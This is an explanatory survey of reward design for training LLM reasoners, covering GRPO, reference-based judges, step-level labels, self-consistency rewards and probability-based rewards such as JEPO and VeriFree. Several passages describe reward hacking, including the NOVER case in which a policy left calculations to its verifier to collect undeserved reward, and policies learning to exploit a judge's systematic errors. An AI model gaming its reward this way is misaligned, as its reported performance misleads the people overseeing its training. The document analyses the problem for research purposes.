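# Reward models for LLM reasoning that use reference solutions or self-consistency

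## How reasoning models are trained on rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers build much of this ability through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known correct one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model using little more than this comparison and a check of the response's layout, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

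But many problems come without a known answer, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Researchers have therefore tried to make fuller use of known solutions, and also to do without them by rewarding agreement among the model's own answers. Nearly all the published experiments on these two approaches use open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about larger models or other subjects.

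### Policies, rollouts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Here the policy is the language model itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the set-up token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability to every possible next token.

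A rollout is one complete response sampled from those probabilities, including the reasoning chain and final answer. Because sampling is random, the same model will often get a problem right in one rollout and wrong in the next, and training uses this variation.

An outcome reward is a single score for the whole rollout, and it usually depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each step, and a model that gives such scores is a process reward model (PRM). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that process rewards are appealing because they locate the point where a chain starts to fail. However, a person or a model has to decide what counts as a step and then label the steps.

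Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which a fixed test can determine the outcome reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the term. Its method gives a constant reward for a verifiably correct response and zero for anything else. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the reference answer. For code, a program can run the response against test cases. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR modestly improved the GSM8K score of the 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been through other training, from 84.3% to 87.6%.

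### From a reward to an update

The training algorithm uses a reward, which is a single number, to change billions of parameters. It first converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic rule, in which the advantage multiplies the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. This gradient is the direction of parameter change that would make the rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and one that is larger in magnitude moves them further.

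The baseline used to come from a second network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a value model about as large as the policy to predict the reward, at a considerable cost in memory and computation. DeepSeek's researchers dispensed with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one problem and measures each against the rest:

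A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Recent work such as *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) still starts from this formula, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and four rollouts give the answers 12, 12, 15 and 9. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433.

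| Rollout's answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(The figure of 0.433 is the population standard deviation. Software that uses the sample version gets 0.5, and advantages of −0.5 and +1.5.)

The update makes the third rollout more likely and the other three less likely. It penalizes the answers 12 and 9 equally, even though two rollouts agree on 12, whereas a reward for agreement would have favoured 12. Successes count for more when they are rare, because if three of the four rollouts had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.58, and the one failure −1.73.

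Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the reward's scale. *DAPO* (2025), a full training system published by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and their partners, scores answers 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which would give the same four advantages as above. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0 and 1 would give advantages of −0.25 and +0.75.

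If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem's rewards. *DAPO* avoids this by sampling until the batch contains only problems with both right and wrong rollouts. This was the last in a series of changes, and adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on how far one round of updates can go. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and gives no further credit once this ratio leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, if a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.01, it gets credit only for increases up to 0.012.

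With an outcome reward, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. Training therefore makes a sound first step in the rollout that ended at 9 less likely, along with the slip that followed it, and makes a muddled step in the rollout that reached 15 more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a PRM scores each step. The algorithm normalises those scores over all the steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. This is finer-grained, but a later mistake can still lower the advantage of a good early step.

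### The KL penalty

The second half of the GRPO objective is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of the model. It is called the KL penalty, after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token, GRPO divides the reference policy's probability by the current policy's to get a ratio, then computes ratio − log(ratio) − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the reference policy gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the current policy gives it 0.8, the ratio is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. GRPO then multiplies the penalty by a coefficient, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04. This brings the penalty for that token below 0.01, which is small compared with an advantage of 1.73.

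The main argument for the penalty is that it protects abilities the reward does not measure. In *Tulu 3*, weaker penalties let the model drift further, and further drift usually came with lower average scores across all evaluations. Some runs scored higher than the final model on GSM8K but lower on other evaluations.

For training aimed purely at long mathematical reasoning, *DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that the policy has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that recent implementations usually drop it too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The earlier *DeepSeek-R1* used a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step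 run. This limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far it drifts in total.

However, in controlled tests for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of each rollout, with errors rising as training went on. Those runs trained models from scratch, and the KL penalty measured distance from the snapshot that had sampled the rollouts, not from a pretrained model. The results are therefore evidence about the stability of updates, but provide almost none about whether a model keeps its old abilities.

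The penalty also preserves less diversity than the theory suggests. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) starts from the known optimum of the penalised objective, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/coefficient). Two correct responses have the same reward, so if the reference policy writes one twice as often as the other, the optimal policy does too. In practice, RLVR makes outputs less diverse. The penalty doesn't fix a poor reward either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that under majority-vote rewards, a policy can change its few answer tokens with little penalty and leave the reasoning unchanged.

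### Reference answers, reference solutions and the reference policy

The word "reference" is used for three different things in this literature. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats. The reference answer is 6. The reference solution is the working: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The reference policy is a snapshot of a language model, which may well get the problem wrong. The KL penalty uses the snapshot's token probabilities and does not depend on whether its answers are correct.

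GSM8K supplies both the answer and a solution for every problem, but ordinary RLVR uses only the answer. Reference solutions can be used for grading as well as imitation. To collect step labels for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed human annotators the reference solution next to the model's attempt and asked them to identify the first major mistake. An attempt that used a different valid method could still be marked correct.

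### Where the two signals come from

Both signals come from earlier methods that chose among finished responses without changing the model that wrote them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the verifier picked the best of 100 candidates, which helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

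Cobbe and colleagues' method counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Accuracy also began to fall when the verifier had more than 400 candidates to choose from, which they attributed to the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Training a policy against a verifier selects for such solutions far more strongly than sampling does. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* partly because, at scale, they are prone to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement at the task.

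Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers came from flawed reasoning, using a 70-billion-parameter model and majority voting at test time. The share of wrong answers on GSM8K was similar after training on final answers alone (23.5%) and after training on human-written solutions (22.3%). Among the correct answers, however, 19.8% had a mistake in the reasoning after answer-only training, compared with 11.4% after training on solutions. These reasoning-error figures are noisy because they depend heavily on whether one rater or both had to see a mistake.

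*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) greatly expanded step-level supervision. OpenAI had human labellers mark steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. A PRM trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. The solutions it ranked highest were correct for 78.2% of a held-out set of problems from the MATH benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

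Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about choosing among solutions. Liu and colleagues find that the advantage of PRMs is less clear when PRM scores are used to train a policy, because noisy step scores are vulnerable to reward hacking.

The agreement signal comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Self-consistency samples several reasoning chains for one problem and takes the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no labels and no further training. The hypothesis is that a hard problem can be solved correctly in many ways that all give the same answer, while mistakes tend to give different answers. In the four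 rollouts above, too many of the mistakes agreed, so the vote returns the wrong answer, 12. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits problems with numerical answers better than proofs.

### What should stand in for correctness

Researchers disagree about what should stand in for correctness when a program or a model scores a chain. Yang and colleagues sort rewards by where their evidence comes from, and warn that a reward becomes more exposed to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Proposed rewards vary widely in how much they rely on such evidence. A judge model can grade the chain against a reference answer or solution. The reward can instead be the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after writing its chain. Without a reference, the majority answer among the samples can take its place. A more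 cautious version uses the majority answer only after it has been checked against another source of evidence. Developers can also train a separate reward model on agreement among samples and use its scores to train the policy.

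## Judging a reasoning chain against a reference answer or solution

The main argument for scoring a response against a reference is that the standard of correctness stays the same as the policy changes. In the four-rollout example, the reference answer is 15 and will still be 15 after ten thousand updates, so a wrong answer gets no reward however common it becomes. Rewarding agreement instead ties the standard to the policy's own answers. In the example, it would reinforce 12, the updated model would give 12 more often, and 12 would win the next vote by a wider margin.

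A reference also makes the judge's task easier, because the judge mostly has to compare two answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking a response without a reference is as hard as finding its first mistake.

But a program or model still has to decide whether the response agrees with the reference, and its errors can depend on what the policy writes. Most problems with these methods come from that decision.

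### Matching answers by rule

The simplest judge is a matching program like the one *Tulu 3* used on GSM8K. It works well for whole numbers but less well for algebra, because the same expression can be written in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failures by checkers that rely on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. One checker failed to match −4ni with −4in, where the order of the symbols and the typesetting code for i differed. Another failure involved two identical infinite products, one indexed by n and the other by m, where the reference also began with the words "The generating function is".

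Such cases are common outside curated benchmarks. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The share was 45.4% across a wider range of college subjects.

Rules also accept wrong answers. Aggarwal and colleagues tested math-verify, a widely used matching library, on 168 cases where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether an answer matched the reference. Human annotators agreed with math-verify in 10 cases. In the rest, it had rejected 70 correct answers and accepted 88 wrong ones. The researchers picked only disagreements, with equal numbers of answers that math-verify had accepted and rejected, so these figures are weak evidence of its error rate on ordinary problems.

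### Generative verifiers

A language model can see that −4ni and −4in are the same number. A generative verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and writes a verdict. In Su and colleagues' version, the verdict c is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If x is the question, a the reference answer and y_T the last line of the response, the binary reward is:

r = 1 if c = 1, and 0 otherwise

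The soft reward uses the probability that the judge gave to its own verdict:

r = P(1 | x, a, y_T) if c = 1

r = 1 − P(0 | x, a, y_T) if c = 0

r = 0 for any other output

The reward is the probability that the judge outputs 1, so a judge that outputs 1 with probability 0.9 gives a reward of 0.9, and one that outputs 0 with probability 0.7 gives 0.3. The judge reads only the last line, so, like a matching rule, it does not detect bad reasoning.

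Standardising soft rewards within a group can strongly discourage a correct answer because the judge was slightly less sure of it than of the others. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and the judge accepts them with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. GRPO would turn these soft rewards into advantages of +0.85, +0.57, +0.28 and −1.70, whereas binary rewards would all be equal and produce no update. Su and colleagues standardise over the whole training batch instead, which dampens the effect.

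They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on school mathematics and on college questions in many subjects. With REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, training with a matching rule gave 57.2% on mathematics, compared with 62.7% for a 72-billion-parameter judge's binary reward and 62.3% for its soft reward. On the college questions, the rule gave 24.2%, the binary reward 26.6% and the soft reward 30.3%. However, under a variant called REINFORCE++, the soft reward gave 28.8% on those questions and the binary reward 30.3%, so the soft reward's advantage is not settled.

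A judge of that size takes a lot of compute to run on every rollout, and a policy trained with an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter judge scored only 58.8% on mathematics. Su and colleagues closed most of the gap by fine-tuning a small judge on 160,000 of the large judge's verdicts on responses that a policy wrote during its own training. The policy trained with this small judge reached 62.5%.

As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 problems, the policy's mathematics score rose from 63.4% to 65.0% with the small judge. With the matching rule, it rose from 58.2% to 63.1% at 60,000 problems, then fell to 51.7% at 100,000.

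These comparisons warrant caution for two reasons. First, the rule only checked whether the reference text appeared in the response, and the mathematics references averaged between 34 and 54 words, which put rules at a much greater disadvantage than on GSM8K. Second, the 72-billion-parameter judge used to train the small one also graded the final tests. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86), but a policy that had learned to exploit a quirk of this judge would also have scored higher on the tests.

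A poor generative verifier can do more harm than a rule-based one. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR consists largely of competition problems with numerical answers. The Principia Collection has about 249,000 synthetic graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. The table gives the model's average score over all their tests after training, compared with 13.31 before.

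| Judge | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI open-weight model) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of judge hardly mattered when answers were easy to compare. When answers were harder to compare, general-verifier left the model worse than it started, and the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5% to 0.42%. Yet general-verifier had agreed with the human annotators on 83% of the 168 disputed cases, far more often than math-verify.

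The Principia Collection's reference answers are pseudo-labels. Aggarwal and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b each question eight times and kept an answer if at least five attempts agreed. Since gpt-oss-120b was also the most successful judge, it was checking responses against its own majority answers and may have shared their mistakes. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the test problems came from other sources and o3 graded the mathematical objects.

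### Step labels from a reference answer

A reference answer can also provide labels for individual steps. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) describes how Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, does this by sampling. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer.

Suppose a chain for the cookie problem, whose answer is 6, begins with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". If six of eight continuations from there end at 6, the step scores 0.75. If the next step is mistakenly "8 × 10 = 80 cookies", perhaps only one of eight continuations reaches 6, so that step scores 0.125. These scores can be the training labels for a PRM, so humans don't need to mark the steps.

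The score measures the model's chance of finishing correctly from that point. A sound step in a problem that the model can't finish will score low, and a wrong step will score high if the model tends to correct it later. Rizvi and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared its labels with human ones. The method labelled 85% of the wrong steps as wrong, but only 67% of the correct steps as correct. The second figure was only 51% for steps that each corresponded to several steps of the reference solution. This is roughly what one would expect if the model often failed to finish from a good position. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every step needs several continuations.

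### Step labels from a worked solution

In SPARE, Rizvi and colleagues' method, a language model reads the question, the reference solution and the chain it has to judge, and labels every step of the chain in one pass. SPARE therefore uses the working in the reference solution, whereas sampling continuations uses only the final answer.

For each step, the model identifies the relevant sentences of the question, the relevant steps of the reference solution and any related steps elsewhere in the chain. It then writes an explanation, names the type of error if there is one, and labels the step +1 or −1. One step can align with several reference steps, because a chain may merge three lines of working into one. It may also split one line into three. The prompt includes five worked examples of this process. It is also meant to keep the model from marking valid steps wrong because they differ from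 the reference, although comparing a chain with a single reference is harder when a problem has many valid solutions.

Rizvi and colleagues used Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, to write the solutions and label them. They trained a PRM on the labels and used it to choose among 20 sampled solutions per problem. For comparison, they trained an outcome model, whose labels depended only on the final answer. The table gives each model's accuracy with whichever selection method worked better, taking the top-scoring solution or holding a vote weighted by the scores. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require combining several facts.

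| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.9% | 23.4% | 19.7% |
| Outcome model | 79.8% | 23.8% | 34.8% |
| SPARE PRM | 80.3% | 24.1% | 34.9% |

The PRM's lead over the outcome model was half a point or less on all three. Rizvi and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant, but on GSM8K and MuSiQue it is small compared with the gain from having any trained scorer. With 256 solutions per MATH problem, the lead grew to 1.2 points.

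Using the step labels to train the policy itself on pairs of better and worse solutions gave similar results. Accuracy was higher than with pairs chosen by final answer alone: 69.8% versus 69.0% on GSM8K, 23.4% versus 23.1% on MATH, and 38.9% versus 38.2% on MuSiQue. On GSM8K, a further round of training on the reference solutions did better than either, at 70.4%. The policy did not generate new rollouts during this training, so these results are only indirect evidence about SPARE as a reward in GRPO.

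SPARE's clearer benefit is efficiency. It took an average of 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds to label a MATH solution, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for sampled continuations. Label accuracy was nearly the same on a small set of hand-marked MATH solutions, at 76.2% and 76.4% respectively. In a separate comparison that followed Math-Shepherd's set-up, the PRMs trained on each method's labels also did equally well at choosing solutions.

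The mistakes were different, though. SPARE recognised 84% of correct steps but only 70% of wrong ones, the opposite of the pattern with sampled continuations. This leniency may have carried over to the PRMs. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the PRM built on Llama-3 8B passed 91.6% of the correct MATH solutions but located the error in only 6.1% of the flawed ones. A PRM built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model located the error in 16.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAI's human step labels reached 48.0%, but it had a base model specialised for mathematics and about six times as much training data. A PRM that misses most first errors can still help rank finished solutions, but it is a doubtful source of step rewards.

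### Comparing whole responses

Many tasks people give language models have no final answer to extract. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model for such tasks that scores how closely a response resembles a reference response.

Its pretraining needs no judgements of quality. The reward model sees a prompt, two responses from one language model (A1 and A2) and a response from a different one (B1). It learns to give the matching pair the higher score by minimising this loss:

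loss = −log σ(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1))

Here r is the score for a pair of responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Human annotators then rank three responses to each prompt. A second round of training uses the same form of loss to teach the reward model to score the second-best response as closer to the best than the worst is. During reinforcement learning, POLAR compares each rollout with a reference response.

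Training with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%. Most of the gain was outside mathematics; the mathematics score rose from 67.60% to 72.20%.

An ablation on another policy, InternLM3-8B, separates the effect of the reference from that of the pretraining. The policy averaged 59.73% when trained with a conventional reward model that had no reference and no POLAR pretraining. Adding references raised the average to 60.76%, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.18%. In mathematics, the three scores were 83.05%, 83.80% and 85.18%, but the untrained policy already scored 83.11%.

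Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned InternLM3-8B directly on the same references, which helped much less. Its average stayed at 56.4%, and its mathematics score fell to 80.38%. This is good evidence that a reference can be more useful for grading than as an example to imitate.

A response that resembles the reference may still be incorrect. During POLAR's pretraining, a wrong response from the model that produced the reference counts as a better match than a right response from another model, and only the later human rankings counteract this. Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with other learned reward models, so it is unclear whether it would beat a plain answer check on problems where one is possible.

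### How accurate reference-reading judges are

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often judges reach the right verdict when given the reference answer. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in general reasoning, logic and mathematics, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people checked every label. A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two.

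| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.90% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained as a verifier) | 92.55% | 87.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 71.80% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 94.00% | 72.20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 51.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.05% | 43.20% |
| math-verify (rule) | 66.95% | 76.00% |

Good judges are wrong on about 5% of ordinary cases. Scores on the hard set are harder to interpret, because 709 of its 1,000 responses are incorrect and a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. That probably explains why math-verify scores fairly well there. Qwen3-32B was also one of the five models whose disagreements defined the hard set, which lowers its score.

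The reference accounts for much of this accuracy. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the standard set fell from 95.80% to 78.90%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 94.00% to 75.75%.

Judges often reject correct answers that look different from the reference. For instance, they mark a list of values wrong because the order differs, or reject an unsimplified expression that is equal to the simplified one. They also accept wrong answers, and Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models did this more often.

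False rejections and false acceptances affect a GRPO update differently. If two of four rollouts are correct, accurate rewards give them advantages of +1 each and the other two −1. If the judge rejects one of the correct rollouts because of its form, that rollout gets −0.58 and the other correct one gets +1.73. The policy learns to write answers in the form the judge accepts, which has some downside but may do little damage to its mathematics. If all four rollouts are wrong, accurate rewards produce no update. One false acceptance then gives a wrong answer an advantage of +1.73, and the group has no correct rollout to reinforce as well. False acceptances are therefore most dangerous on problems the policy can't yet solve.

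A judge's systematic errors are worse than random ones because reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more frequent. If a judge reliably accepts some kind of wrong response, the policy will tend to produce more of it. Comparing responses against a reference limits this form of reward hacking, but the policy can still learn to produce responses that the judge accepts even though they don't match the reference. The collapse under general-verifier is consistent with this, although Aggarwal and colleagues do not establish the cause.

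A judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a useful but incomplete guide to its value in training. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with several judges and found that those with higher VerifyBench scores generally produced larger gains, while weak ones could make the policy worse. However, Dou and colleagues' two sizes of POLAR predicted human preferences about equally well, yet the larger one led to clearly better policies in several cases.

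### Whether a strong judge needs the reference

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule could not check, using some judges that were given the reference answer and some that were not. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on responses from the policy it would later grade, using gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the correct labels. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.20 before training.

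| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.70 | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.16 | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.24 | 43.41 |

The reference made the judges better at telling right responses from wrong ones, by 16 points for untrained Qwen3-32B and 10 points for the trained judge. But the policies performed about equally well in the end, and the reference helped only when the judge was no stronger than the policy. A likely explanation is that a 32-billion-parameter model can work out many of these answers itself, and the small policy didn't learn to exploit its remaining mistakes. The judge without a reference also had indirect help from a larger model, whose verdicts it had learned from.

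The source of the judge's training responses mattered more. Judges trained on other models' responses led to policy scores of 41.08 and 40.41, below the 41.88 from using Qwen3-32B as a judge without judge training.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar tie. After 100 GRPO steps, a policy trained with a judge without references scored 76.8% on MATH500, and one trained with a reward based on the answer key scored 76.9%. The model scored 72.2% before training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trained policies is −1.75 to +1.50 points. The policy trained with the answer key scored higher on AIME 2025 (13.1% vs. 10.8%) but lower on AIME 2024 (14.4% vs. 16.5%).

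These results weaken the case for references where a much stronger judge is available, but they barely test the argument that references provide a fixed standard. Aggarwal and colleagues' runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, about a tenth of the length of the DeepSeek-R1 run. Their judge was also frozen while the policy trained, so its standard was fixed too. A policy can gradually find a frozen judge's mistakes, and a judge that is 10 points less accurate makes more of them.

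### What laboratories have published

Companies have reported using both rules and reward models that use a reference. DeepSeek relied on rules for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rewards. ByteDance used a reward model for Seed1.5-Thinking because, according to Yan and colleagues, it wanted more precise and robust signals. In its January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI described a reward model for mathematics that uses a reference. Su and colleagues say this model needed about 800,000 training examples for that one subject. They present their own judge, built at Tencent from 160,000 automatic verdicts across many subjects, as a less resource-intensive alternative. Unlike Moonshot's model, it doesn't write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Su and colleagues leave open how much such reasoning helps when the task is only to compare two answers.

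Aggarwal and colleagues' 2026 work, mostly from Meta, goes further by having the judge reason about the whole response. These were research experiments on policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not show what Meta uses for its released models. A laboratory might keep to rules where it can partly to save computation. Yan and colleagues note that a judge that writes out its verdicts can need about as much computation as generating the rollouts, whereas a matching program needs almost none.

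## Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely

A generative verifier adds a second model to the training run, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. *NOVER* (2025) describes this happening with general-verifier, the small judge that Aggarwal and colleagues used in training that made their model worse. The policy sketched the first steps of a solution and left the calculation to the verifier, which then solved the problem itself and gave the response an undeserved reward.

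Several methods use the reference answer without a judge. The policy writes its reasoning, a program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward depends on the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. In the cookie problem, if the policy gives "6" a probability of 0.9 after one chain and 0.2 after another, the first chain gets a higher reward. Computing the probability takes one pass through the model and generates no text. In *NOVER*, it took about 5% of training time.

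### The objective and its lower bound

Let x be the problem, z a reasoning chain and a* the reference answer. The policy gives the reference answer a probability of π(a* | x, z) after writing z. Averaging over all the chains it might write gives its overall chance of producing the reference answer:

π(a* | x) = E_z[π(a* | x, z)]

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, set out to maximise the log of this quantity. The difficulty is that samples do not give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the log of an average. Their method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), therefore maximises something that can be estimated and is never larger. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

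log E_z[π(a* | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log π(a* | x, z)]

Suppose the policy generates two reasoning chains equally often, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.5, and its log is −0.69. The average of the two log probabilities is lower, at −1.20. The log of the average and the average of the logs are equal only when the reference answer has the same probability after every chain.

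For one sampled chain, the gradient of the lower bound has two parts:

log π(a* | x, z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z)

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the log-probability as the chain's reward. The second is supervised learning, which makes the reference answer more probable after this chain, whatever the chain contains. If the policy wrote no chain, only the second part would remain, and JEPO would be the same as fine-tuning on the reference answers.

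A tighter version samples n chains and takes the log of their average probability. Each chain's advantage is that log minus the same log computed without the chain. In the example, the good chain gets log 0.5 − log 0.1 = +1.61, and the poor one gets log 0.5 − log 0.9 = −0.59. The basic version, with the same kind of baseline, would give +2.20 and −2.20. A poor chain therefore costs less in the tighter version, provided that another chain in the group works. (Tang and colleagues then rescale the advantages and clip them to between −1 and 1.)

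The JEPO paper compares JEPO with reinforcement learning that uses a SymPy answer checker, training Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH with four chains of thought per problem. Training with the checker led to higher rewards on the training problems, but the tighter version of JEPO did about as well on the test problems. On proofs, which no simple program can check, JEPO made the reference proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did.

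LaTRO, an earlier method introduced in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024), has almost the same reward as the basic version of JEPO. It subtracts log[π(z | x) / π_ref(z | x)], where π_ref is the reference policy. This amounts to a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for chains that the reference policy was unlikely to write. LaTRO outperformed both the untrained models and supervised fine-tuning on several models, including Mistral-7B.

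### Using the probability itself

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, leave out the log. The reward in their method, VeriFree, is simply:

r = π(a* | x, z)

VeriFree rewards a reasoning chain with the probability that the policy's answer after it would exactly match the reference. It also multiplies the supervised part of the gradient, which trains the policy to write the reference answer after the chain, by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. JEPO and LaTRO would still train the policy to write "6" after that chain, which might teach it to disconnect its answers from its reasoning. VeriFree gives the chain little weight because "6" is improbable after it.

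VeriFree's reward is also less noisy than a reward from checking a sampled answer. Suppose the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.7 after a particular chain. If a program samples an answer and checks it, the same chain gets a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%. The average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. VeriFree gives the chain 0.7 every time. Rewards still vary from chain to chain, so if p is the reference answer's probability after a randomly sampled chain:

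Var(checked reward) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

VeriFree keeps the first term and removes the second, which is never negative. Zhou and colleagues prove the matching result for the gradient, that the VeriFree estimate has no more variance than the one from sampling and checking. Tang and colleagues prove the same result for a version that compares each chain with the others in its group.

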